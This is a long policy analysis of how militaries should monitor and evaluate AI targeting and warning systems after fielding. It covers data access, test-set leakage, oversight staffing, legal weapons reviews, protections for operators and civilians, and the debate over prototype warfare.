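| The enemy introduces a new decoy | Precision wherever the decoy may be present | New recordings with ground truth |
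| Ninety days pass | All rates against an active enemy | A new random sample |

The 90-day limit is arbitrary, but a fixed deadline doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. If it passes without a new sample, the unit should keep the old result on record but stop presenting it as the system's current performance.

When field data expires, a force can limit how widely units use the system until new evidence arrives, rather than withdraw it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for airliners. Flight tests before certification might provide evidence from 1,000 flights, while a successful type may make more than 60 million. At the start, regulators need only enough evidence to cover the first six months with a small fleet. Experience from those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet.

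Use of a drone model would have to expand more slowly. Starting from a uniform prior, after 1,000 independent uses without a failure, the chance that the next 100 will also be failure-free is 91 per cent. For the next 1,000 it is 50 per cent, and for the next 10,000 it is 9 per cent. Aircraft engineers can justify larger steps because analysis of the software's design gives them prior confidence that it has no dangerous faults. Nobody can yet justify the same confidence in a model that learned from images, so each stage should be small relative to the number of failure-free uses so far. If the developers retrain the model between stages, only the evidence that carries over to the new version should count when they set the size of the next stage.

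## Who controls the data, and who judges the system?

Evidence with an expiry date is useful only if someone notices when it expires, can obtain new data and has the authority to restrict the system in the meantime. The unit that records the data, the company that built the system, the office that bought it and the testers who judge it usually belong to different organisations with different interests.

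### American rules for systems in service

The most detailed public rules are in the Pentagon's December 2024 manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which extends testing into a system's years of service. Besides the monitoring plan and drift detection, the manual requires each programme manager to set criteria that will trigger a new operational test or a performance report. For the hypothetical drone, these might be a new camera, a retrained model or a fall in precision below 70 per cent. Testers must also support safeguards in the fielded system, such as automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version.

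The manual sets no thresholds. The programme manager chooses the retest triggers and also answers for the schedule and budget, and a loose trigger avoids an expensive retest. DOT&E reviews test strategies only for programmes on its oversight list, where it can object to a trigger that is too loose.

Testers can do little of this without data from the developer. The manual makes the programme manager responsible for giving testers the developer's datasets and trained models, with the rights to use them. Test organisations also help write the contracts, which should secure access to the training methods and settings.

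The manual excludes both generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The U.S. Department of War's official list of manuals, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes changes up to July 2026 but shows no revision to this one. By then, according to Kane and Chaudhry, the Department had authorised eight suppliers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, for its most highly classified networks.

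### The weapons directive and the British rules

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) responsible for setting standards for data collection after fielding. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

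The list sensibly includes changes made by the enemy, which a record of software versions would not show. But "substantially" is open to dispute, because developers who retrain a model every 90 days could treat each version as a minor change, even if the eighth version, two years later, behaves very differently from the one the officials approved.

The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it would not cover the hypothetical drone or a program that only recommends targets, although either may determine where the artillery fires. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA, and has urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and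 limit its use of waivers.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to every defence project that includes AI, including those that are not weapons. It requires teams to define the conditions in which the AI has performed acceptably, then monitor its performance and whether it is still operating in those conditions. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must take it out of service until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. After an update, testers must check the old behaviours as well as the new ones.

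These rules are broader than the American ones, but the Ministry describes them as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates the safety of British military aircraft, acknowledges that AI may create risks that are hard to quantify. It cannot yet say how to resolve them unless the design of the wider system keeps them contained.

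Each major British defence organisation has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal. These officers work for the organisations whose AI they oversee, so they are more like internal auditors than like DOT&E. In December 2025, the UK Ministry of Defence was considering updating its policy. Its outside advisers suggested that future doctrine could look at how organisations trace the many small actions that AI has informed, and how people checked the AI each time, according to the Ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025).

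### Data that the company can read and the government cannot

A government that owns every memory card from a drone still cannot read the log independently if the company stores it in a format that only its own software opens. The company then decides which entries the software displays and what counts as one detection. If the drone wrongly marks the same tractor as a target ten times and the software merges these marks into one event, the software reports one error instead of ten. An evaluator needs the raw entries and a description of the format to notice this.

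Under American procurement rules, the government's rights in technical data depend mainly on who paid for the development. For commercial software, the government normally gets the same licence as other customers unless it negotiates a broader one. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said in 2023 that failing to secure enough rights for the F-35 fighter had been a serious mistake. British rules recommend, but do not require, that contracts settle who owns the data, algorithms, models and tests.

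Language models add another dependency if the supplier runs them on its own servers. The supplier may retire a version a few months after its release. If investigators later want to know why that version listed a missile battery that wasn't there, they can read the saved text but cannot run the model again. A contract can require the supplier to keep every version the force has used in operations, or to deposit a copy of each with the government.

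The supplier may also limit what the force does with the model. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. Removing those limits would give the Pentagon more control over how it uses a model, but would not by itself give testers access to the training data or the logs.

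### Units, secrecy and allies

Units have reasons to withhold data. Raw video may reveal their tactics or mistakes, and a commander who expects a poor score may send data only from the good flights. In 2021 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks instructed the Pentagon to treat all its data as a shared resource. That instruction is hard to enforce if nobody outside a unit knows what it has recorded. Evaluators should therefore receive the full list of launches first, then choose for themselves which logs they want.

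Secrecy limits who can check a system and where a force can use it. Under the British rules, a model developed with classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data. It may need a higher classification, because a large collection of records can reveal more than any single record. A model developed with the most useful combat footage could therefore be too secret to put on a cheap drone that the enemy is likely to capture.

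Officials also complain about the classification system. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that a Pentagon memo blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the Department's mission. Faster declassification would help outside evaluators, but some results, such as error rates broken down by weather and camouflage, will have to stay secret even in a well-run system. A force could still publish how many cases it checked, how it chose them and who checked them.

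Working with allies makes the data harder to share and interpret. Before a British force uses a foreign model, the responsible officer must be satisfied that the model and its data meet British policy, but the ally may be unwilling to disclose enough to show this. Policies on the human role also differ. American weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", while the British standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. If one army requires a second sensor before an operator accepts a mark and another does not, their operators will reject different shares of the same marks. An analyst who pools the two logs could mistake this difference in procedure for a difference in the model.

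### Field data as training material

Developers and testers both want field data because it includes the conditions in which the model fails. But a recording that developers have used to train the model is no longer a fair test of it.

The American manual deals with this by separating the data. Developers train and adjust the model on two datasets and share a third with the testers, so that both evaluate the model consistently. The testers also keep an independent set that developers never see and that contains no examples from the others. It should include unfamiliar inputs and grow over time. The programme manager and the test organisations together appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data. Britain similarly requires a separate team to have its own verification data, preferably from a different collection effort, though that team could still work for the same company as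 the developers.

Even a strict ban on sharing examples between the training and test sets can fail with video. Suppose a drone films a tank for 20 seconds at 25 frames a second, and the 500 frames are split at random, 400 for the developers and 100 for the testers. The two sets have no frame in common, but the model has trained on the same tank that appears in the test frames, in the same light and from almost the same angle. The testers should withhold whole sorties, and preferably whole areas or weeks, before the developers see any of the footage.

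A hidden test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and the testers score them all on the same 200 images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best will score about 76 per cent on average, by luck. Developers who keep the winner and build on it are gradually fitting their model to images they have never seen. Testers can slow this by limiting the number of submissions and reporting only whether a version passed.

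Dividing the data is harder when recordings are rare. If only six sorties filmed tanks under snow-covered nets, the developers could probably improve the model fastest by training on all six, but then nobody could use those recordings to check whether the training had worked. Giving developers and evaluators three each would leave both with very little. A reasonable compromise is to withhold new recordings from the developers for a fixed period, perhaps six months, and release them once newer ones have replaced them, since old footage becomes a poorer test of performance in the current war.

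Testers may not know what data a commercial model was trained on. Soldiers and news organisations post large amounts of combat video online, and the supplier may have trained the model on it. Testers cannot rule this out unless the supplier lets them inspect its training data, so recordings that have never been public are the safer test.

### Who may evaluate, and with how many people

Section 4171 of Title 10, the American law on operational testing, bars a company that helped develop or produce a system from setting the criteria for data collection and evaluation in that system's operational test. The rule suits a dedicated test with a start and an end, but it is less clear how it applies when the same company analyses a year of combat logs that nobody has designated as an operational test. The company's engineers often understand the logs best and should be available to explain them. An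 independent evaluator should still choose the sample, decide what counts as an error and write the conclusion.

Section 139 gives the Director of DOT&E access to all Department records and data that the Director considers necessary. But access to records that only a contractor holds depends heavily on the terms of the contract.

DOT&E normally reports to Congress on a major programme before the Pentagon decides on full-rate production. If the Pentagon decides to use the system in operations before then, section 4171 requires DOT&E to report as soon as practicable after that decision. Legislators can then learn what remains untested while units are already relying on the system. But the requirement covers only major programmes and others that the Director designates. A language model that a command adopts through an existing contract may never fall under it.

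DOT&E also has far fewer people to do this work, because in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The services' own test agencies, which run most operational tests, remained in place. But the services also buy and use the weapons, and DOT&E exists partly to check their conclusions.

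DOT&E says it is gradually adopting automated tools for collecting operational data. These will make up for some of the lost labour but will help less with the slowest work, because someone still has to establish what each of 100 sampled marks really was and find out why a crew rejected a correct one.

### The 2026 push for speed

GAO describes the January 2026 strategy as putting the Pentagon on a wartime footing. The strategy requires the Department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. The board could presumably waive much of the December 2024 manual, which is a departmental rule, but not section 4171.

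National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, repeated the one-month goal for deploying new models and called for removing "unnecessary barriers". One of its four pillars is assurance, meaning that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry observe that the memorandum made no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it.

Supporters of speed argue that delay also harms people. Suppose an existing tool misses 10 threats per 1,000 flights and a new one misses 6. If crews fly 1,000 flights a month, they will miss 24 more threats during a six-month approval process than they would have with the new tool. The January strategy argues that moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned AI. Members of Britain's advisory panel also want the Ministry of Defence to consider the ethical risks of not using AI. Supporters can also argue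 that field use reveals problems no test would find, and that a model which spends a year in testing may be several generations old when it reaches the troops.

Slow procedures are not always careful. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, most of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, blame slow adoption partly on uncertainty about what developers have to prove (*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, 2025). They expect clear requirements to get products to users sooner. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the strategy but agree that many of the barriers it removed were "long overdue for removal".

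The argument from delay holds only if the new tool is better in service. If it misses 6 threats per 1,000 flights in the supplier's demonstration but 15 in dust, crews in a desert would lose 30 warnings over six months of early use instead of gaining 24. Only an evaluation can show which is happening, so somebody has to carry one out, though it need not be finished before fielding.

A month allows some useful testing. Suppose reviewers check 100 independent answers from a language model on each of 22 working days and find no serious errors. By the rule of three, this supports a rate of serious errors below about 0.14 per cent. That may be good enough for summarising cargo movements. But if staff asked the model 10,000 similar questions a day about targets, it could still make 13 or 14 serious errors daily.

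Critics therefore focus on what happens after the 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has added suppliers without a matching increase in evaluators, test infrastructure or legal staff. They also think haste can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it. The Department missed its own July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects and, by mid-August, had said nothing about their status.

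GAO's findings support the concern about capacity. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). At that time the Department reported 378 uses of AI. The services and agencies do most of the work themselves, so the three staff do not have to review every system, but they can hardly follow up many problems.

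GAO recommended that the Pentagon's chief AI officer address the staffing needs and define members' roles and how often they meet in the forum that is supposed to resolve such issues. The Department had also moved the chief AI officer down a level in August 2025, from reporting to the deputy secretary to working under the research chief. GAO's recommendations concern management and don't show that any particular system is unsafe, but the problems they address make it less likely that someone would notice an unsafe system.

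The case for speed is strongest when a tool is easy to withdraw, its mistakes do little harm and are quickly noticed, and a funded team is monitoring it. The case is much weaker for choosing targets, where a mistake can kill people and may never be discovered. A 30-day goal that applies to every use of a model does not account for this difference. Kapusta and colleagues offer the better principle that approval should depend on continued monitoring and on revalidating the system periodically or after significant events. Under that principle, a unit that stopped collecting data would lose its permission to use the system.

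### The people in the log

The log used to measure how well the drone's model recognises tanks also records that a particular operator mistakenly accepted a tractor as a tank after six seconds. Operators will reasonably ask who can see that entry and whether it can end their careers.

Civil aviation has dealt for decades with the problem that people may hide mistakes if they fear punishment. Many airlines download data from routine flights to find dangerous habits, such as unstable approaches to a runway, before they cause a crash. The US Federal Aviation Administration does not use data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. For the same reason, the American military separates safety investigations, in which witnesses can be promised confidentiality, from legal investigations that can lead to punishment.

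A complete ban on using recordings against anyone would go too far, because a force cannot properly investigate a suspected war crime if it cannot use its best evidence. Victims also have a claim to the recordings. In 1998 a low-flying US Marine Corps jet cut the cable of a cable car near Cavalese, Italy, and killed 20 people. The navigator destroyed a videotape from the flight, and military courts dismissed both him and the pilot from the service for obstructing justice. The victims' families had a strong claim to that tape, and people harmed by an AI-assisted strike have a similar claim to the log.

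Fear of punishment can also corrupt the data used to judge the AI. Chicago police acknowledged in 2015 that about 80 per cent of their dashboard-camera videos had no sound, because of operator error and in some cases deliberate destruction. Suppose drone crews make serious mistakes on 8 of 100 missions and erase the logs of 10 missions, including 5 of those 8. The remaining logs show mistakes on 3 of 90 missions, or 3.3 per cent instead of 8 per cent. If the erasures began when the crews started using the AI, an analyst might credit the AI with the apparent improvement.

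Recording operators can distort their behaviour even when nobody tampers with the data. If they get into trouble for rejecting a correct mark but not for accepting a wrong one, they will accept more marks, and the log will seem to show growing trust in the model. Britain's advisory panel wants more emphasis on ways for people to disagree with the machine, but a force that ranked its operators by override rates would discourage them from disagreeing.

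A workable arrangement would make recording automatic, log every gap and tell crews the rules in advance. The rules might look like this:

| Use of the log | Who sees it | Are crews identified? | Can it lead to punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the system's performance | Independent evaluators | No | No |
| Retraining the model | Developers | No | No |
| Coaching a crew | The crew and its instructors | Yes | Only for criminal or deliberate acts |
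| Investigating deaths or a suspected crime | Authorised investigators | Yes | Yes |

Removing names gives little protection in a unit with four operators, since everyone knows who was on duty. Evaluators should therefore combine results from several units before publishing them. They should also be required to report any suspected crime they find, because otherwise people could use the protected channel to hide crimes.

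The log can also clear an operator. If it shows that the screen displayed "tank, 0.99" for two seconds while headquarters demanded an immediate answer, the designers or the commander may bear more of the responsibility. Crews have less reason to switch off a recorder that also preserves the orders they received and the information the system gave them.

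## When does an operation become an experiment on people?

Rules about logs can protect the crews who operate a system, but the people under a drone have not agreed to anything, and many do not know it is there. Whether gathering data wrongs them depends largely on what changes for them because somebody wants to learn from the data. A useful test is whether the crew would have acted the same way if nobody had planned to analyse the results.

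### Four ways to gather data

| Practice | Example with the hypothetical drone | What changes for people in the area |
|---|---|---|
| Recording ordinary use | The crew flies a planned mission and analysts keep the log | Nothing, except that the force keeps video of them |
| Shadow running | A new model processes the video, but nobody sees its marks | Nothing, as long as nobody acts on the marks |
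| Varying the AI's use in order to learn | A random draw decides which missions use the AI | The draw decides which kind of error they are exposed to |
| Fielding an immature system to finish testing it | Crews use a model with known gaps so that developers can find the others | They face errors that more testing might have removed |

Recording can do some harm, because the video may show residents who have nothing to do with the fighting. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states not to use data gathered in violation of human rights in any system that contributes to the use of force.

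Random assignment is easiest to defend when nobody knows which option is safer. Doctors call this uncertainty equipoise and generally require it before they randomise patients. But patients also consent to the trial and can leave it, while a family living under the drone can do neither. If the results begin to show that one option kills more civilians, the force has to stop assigning options at random, even if the analysts want a larger sample.

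Every system enters service with some undiscovered faults, so the line between an operation and an experiment on people is blurred. An operation becomes an experiment when developers skip a test they could have run because they expect to learn the answer in combat. For example, if they never test a drone's model on ambulances, they will only discover that it mistakes them for rocket launchers when it does so with people inside.

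### Which systems need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to review whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a state studies a weapon and continues through development, purchase and entry into service. More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites an estimate that fewer than 20 are known to conduct such reviews.

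The United States and Israel have not joined, but both review new weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Buchan argues that all states have a narrower duty, because the Geneva Conventions oblige them to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. That duty would require states to review a weapon before fielding it, but not at earlier stages, and they would not have to review it against other branches of law such as human rights.

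American reviews also cover less equipment. They apply to weapons and weapon systems, whereas Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, usually understood as equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system, because an unbroken chain leads from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. Lavender and Gospel, a similar Israeli system that marks buildings, only advise human analysts, but Buchan counts them as means of warfare because they help the analysts find targets. By that reasoning, Britain, which has joined the Protocol, would have to review the hypothetical drone. The United States would have to do so under its policy only if its lawyers considered the drone an integral part of the artillery it serves.

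Reviewers first look for a specific ban on the weapon. If there is none, they ask whether its normal or expected use would comply with the general rules, according to *Legal review of new weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross. Reviewers have traditionally left much of the law on choosing targets to commanders, who know the situation on the ground. In *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, Vestner and Rossi argue that reviewers of AI used in targeting must assess compliance with that law too. This makes sense because the software now does part of the commander's work of telling a tank from a tractor.

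Approval can come with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of when they may use it. If the vehicle's log records neither speed nor weather, nobody can check later whether the reviewer set the right limits.

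### When a fielded system counts as new

Lawyers disagree about how much a system has to change before it needs another review. Buchan argues that only a material change makes an existing system "new". Software that defends a state's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to attack an enemy's, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. Buchan therefore rejects the view of Australia's defence department, and of the legal scholars Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders, that reviews of autonomous weapons should continue throughout their service. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is stricter than Buchan about software, arguing that the duty to review should apply again whenever an update, retraining or learning in the field changes the system's behaviour, because the reviewed system is then no longer the one in use.

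The stricter rule would be hard to follow with a system such as GAMBLER, which American soldiers can retrain within hours. Buchan's rule is easier to follow, but somebody still has to decide whether a retrained model has changed materially. They could check by running the old and new models on the same stored video, since a version number doesn't show how much a model has changed. If the old model marked 2 of 1,000 ambulances as rocket launchers and the new one marks 15, the change is material even though the model's function is the same. A force could monitor the error rate continuously and call in the lawyers when the rate crosses a limit they set in advance.

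The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is in force, but *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports warnings, some from within the defence industry, that AI weapons may enter service without rigorous review.

If instead the software is unchanged but the log shows an error that the tests missed, the system is probably not new on Buchan's reading. But the reviewers relied on test results that now look too good, so the conditions they attached to their approval may be too loose. The log may also show that crews do not use the system as the reviewers expected. If the reviewers assumed that operators would study each mark for a minute, but operators take six seconds, the reviewers approved a different use from the one that occurs in practice. British policy, as Buchan quotes it, requires a further review after any change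 in a system's "use or capability", which could cover this case.

A state that buys a weapon must review it itself and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another state's approval. A drone's record in Ukraine can therefore inform a British review but not replace it. Human Rights Watch adds that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Reviews are usually secret, so outsiders can rarely tell whether an error in the field has led to a new review.

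### Known errors and the duty to take precautions

The duty to take precautions applies to every attack, whether or not the system counts as new. Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The ICRC's study of customary law lists similar duties, which the ICRC considers binding on the United States and Israel as well.

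Human Rights Watch argues that these duties presuppose that the attacker can foresee, with sufficient confidence, how a system will perform. Geairon (2026) similarly argues in *Deciding under algorithms* that AI that supports decisions leaves the rules unchanged but alters what commanders can anticipate. Field data have the same effect. Before anyone checks, mistaking ambulances for launchers in fog is one of many errors the drone's model might make. Once analysts find that 8 of 100 "launchers" marked in fog were ambulances, a commander who has seen the figure can foresee the harm. The commander might then require a second sensor in fog, restrict the drone to areas without civilian traffic, or stop using its marks.

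People who know a system's error rate do not always take more care. According to the officers' disputed account of Lavender, some staff checked its targets only briefly even though they knew how often it was wrong. An error rate can even do harm if officers treat it as permission to make that many mistakes. The law requires a judgement about each target, so a low error rate does not make an attack on a particular house lawful.

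These duties also support an argument for monitoring, since checking a sample of marks is arguably a feasible precaution if a force can do it without much difficulty. The treaty does not mention logs or error rates, so this is an interpretation of "feasible" and not settled law. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that a force that chooses a fast AI system should not use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for failing to check targets. By the same reasoning, a force that chose not to record errors would have a weak excuse for not knowing about them.

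The knowledge also has to reach the right person. If the error counts stay with the company that built the model, the officer who approves a strike may honestly know nothing about them. A reviewer's checklist is a sensible place for the figures if somebody updates it when new data arrive.

### Soldiers as research subjects

American research rules protect soldiers in some studies of their behaviour but not in others. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* summarises the Pentagon's instruction on human research, as amended in July 2025. The instruction does not count operational tests as human research. It also does not count evaluations done only to assess a Pentagon programme, if the results go only to the officials who run or oversee it.

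A psychologist who wants to publish a study of how fatigue affects drone operators' decisions to reject the model's marks is normally doing human research. An evaluator who counts the same rejections solely for a report to the officials who oversee the drone programme is not doing human research, even though the operators have done the same work.

In research, superiors may not influence their subordinates to take part, and must stay away when researchers recruit those subordinates and ask for their consent. If researchers recruit a group for a study with more than minimal risk, an independent ombudsperson must be present. The consent form must mention any risk to a participant's security clearance, which could matter to an operator whose mistakes end up in a data set. The dangers of military duty do not count as minimal risk, so a researcher cannot use the enemy fire soldiers already face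 to argue that a study in combat poses only minimal risk.

The people who run an activity may have an interest in calling it a test rather than human research. The US Department of the Air Force's *DoDI 3216.02 DAFI 40-402* therefore bars personnel, including test and evaluation staff, from deciding whether their own activities are human research.

### Why research rules rarely protect civilians

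The Pentagon's instruction applies to both public and secret research, at home and abroad. But it gives civilians near the fighting little protection, because the rules exclude operational tests and do not count an "authorized operational activity" as human research. A commander who compares two targeting models during real missions could probably rely on one of these exclusions.

The research rules give the residents of a town a say in a military trial only if it counts as an experiment on them rather than as an operation. When the Pentagon pays for research on a person as an "experimental subject", section 980 of Title 10 requires advance informed consent from that person or a legal representative. The Department of the Air Force lists the conditions for a waiver, which include that the research must advance a medical product and have the potential to benefit the subject directly. A trial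 of a targeting model could not meet those conditions, so it would be unlawful without the residents' consent if they counted as experimental subjects.

International law also restricts experiments on people, but mainly to protect those in an enemy's power. The Fourth Geneva Convention bans medical or scientific experiments on such civilians unless the person's own medical treatment requires it. The drafters were thinking of prisoners and people under occupation. The ban does not clearly cover a family whose house a model has misidentified in territory the attacker does not control, so that family has to rely on the rules about attacks.

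### The dispute over learning from combat

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Project Maven, described its approach in 2018 as "prototype warfare", which means putting early versions of equipment into real use and improving them quickly. Toby Whitmarsh and Arnel David argued for this approach in the US Army War College's journal War Room in 2019. According to Hoijtink's critical study *Prototype warfare* (2022), they want soldiers to take calculated risks with "a higher than normal tolerance for failure".

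The argument for using a system early is that waiting can do harm. RUSI's *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain* describes a Royal Navy with too few ships for its missions, and argues that the navy needs a varied mix of equipment that can change faster than the enemy's countermeasures. To limit the risk, the paper proposes improving prototypes in steps and scaling up only selected ones. The argument for early use is even stronger for a force under attack, because soldiers and civilians may die while a useful system is still being tested.

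Advocates can also point to the danger of fighting without measuring, since Patriot's clock error was discovered in 1991 only through Israeli recordings. Making those recordings put nobody at extra risk, so the example strongly supports recording ordinary use, but not fielding a system before it is ready.

Hoijtink replies that prototype warfare is largely immune to failure. If every result counts as valuable data, a failed trial becomes a reason for another trial, and armed forces can always answer critics by pointing to lessons learned. Other people "over there" suffer the consequences of the failures. This criticism is convincing when nobody has written down beforehand what would count as failure. It is weaker against a trial with a published limit, such as ending use after two confirmed attacks on civilian vehicles, although that limit still allows the first two attacks.

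Hoijtink's main example is a data centre that the Dutch army set up in March 2020 to analyse online information about the pandemic. The centre also tracked protest movements, and it had no legal basis for collecting such data on Dutch citizens. When a newspaper revealed this, the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, told parliament that the centre was merely "experimental in character", though she later paused its work. Nobody used the centre to choose targets, and the case cannot show how often battlefield trials harm people, but it does show an official using the word "experiment" to excuse a lower standard.

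Companies have an interest in early fielding too. *Prototype Warfare*, a sales page from the British defence company Roke, offers to bypass "lengthy procurement cycles" by testing new technology in real operations. *Deploying Prototype Warfare*, from QinetiQ, another British company, also favours using technology at an earlier stage, but describes doing so safely as the challenge. An article in Small Wars Journal that supports the idea concedes that such equipment is "rather immature". It proposes fielding only prototypes that have succeeded in trials, and only in small numbers.

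Human Rights Watch does not think small numbers and quick withdrawal are enough. It welcomes "responsible iteration", but objects to iterating on the battlefield against real people instead of establishing a system's behaviour beforehand. An attacker who cannot foresee a weapon's effects breaks the law by attacking, even if the developers later learn from it. The organisation wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states meet several conditions, including reliability and meaningful human control.

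The strongest argument against a moratorium is that people also make targeting errors. If a model would make fewer, keeping it out of service would lead to more civilian deaths. Testing that argument requires evidence about both error rates, which can be gathered without anyone acting on the model's output. Even a model with a lower error rate could cause more errors in total if it lets the force attack many more targets. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025), by a reporter who accompanied Ukrainian drone units, argues that the race to innovate has weakened the distinction between civilians and combatants. If so, comparing error rates would not reveal that effect.

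### The same error rate in two systems

Suppose a force has two new AI systems. One warns soldiers at a base of incoming drones, and the other nominates buildings as targets. In a month, each finds 90 of 100 real threats or targets and also flags 10 false ones, so one in ten of its flags is wrong.

Without the warning system, sentries notice 60 of the 100 drones in time. The system warns of those 60 and 30 others. Its 10 false alarms send soldiers to shelter for nothing. The soldiers are no worse off than before when it misses the other 10 drones, as long as the sentries keep watching. Everyone usually knows within minutes whether an alarm was right. The soldiers may not be free to refuse the system, but their commander can tell them its error rate, and they benefit when it works.

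The 10 false nominations are homes. If reviewing officers reject 6, the force attacks the other 4. The people inside do not know that a model has marked their home, and they gain nothing from its 90 correct answers. The force may never discover the error, because the bomb destroys much of the evidence. The promise to learn from early use is therefore hardest to keep for the system whose errors do the most harm.

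The case for early fielding is strong for the warning system. Human Rights Watch's moratorium would not stop it, provided that nobody used the warnings to choose targets. Shadow running is normally the cautious choice, but here it would do harm. Each month the system would detect 30 drones that the sentries had missed, and nobody would be warned. If one in ten of those drones killed a soldier, three soldiers would die each month. The force should switch the warnings on as soon as it has reasonable evidence that they help. If it did not have enough systems for every base, it could still assign them at random and compare the bases that had them with those that did not.

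Shadow running suits the nomination system much better. Staff choose targets as before, while analysts check a sample of the model's nominations. Most of the buildings that only the model nominated will still be standing, so the analysts have a better chance of finding out what they were. If the staff's own choices include 8 homes a month, and tests on stored cases suggest that officers using the model would let through only 4 for the same number of attacks, the advocates have a serious argument for fielding it. A launcher that only the model found may fire while fielding is delayed. The force must weigh that danger against the risk to people in wrongly marked homes, which it cannot estimate until it has checked the nominations.

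The warning system's advantage depends on what the force connects to it. If engineers link it to an automatic gun, each of the 10 false alarms fires the gun, perhaps at birds, but perhaps at a friendly drone or a civilian aircraft. The detection software and its error rate are unchanged, but the system is now part of a weapon, as in Iron Dome. It needs a legal review before anyone switches on the gun, and a month of successful warnings would not be enough to pass that review.
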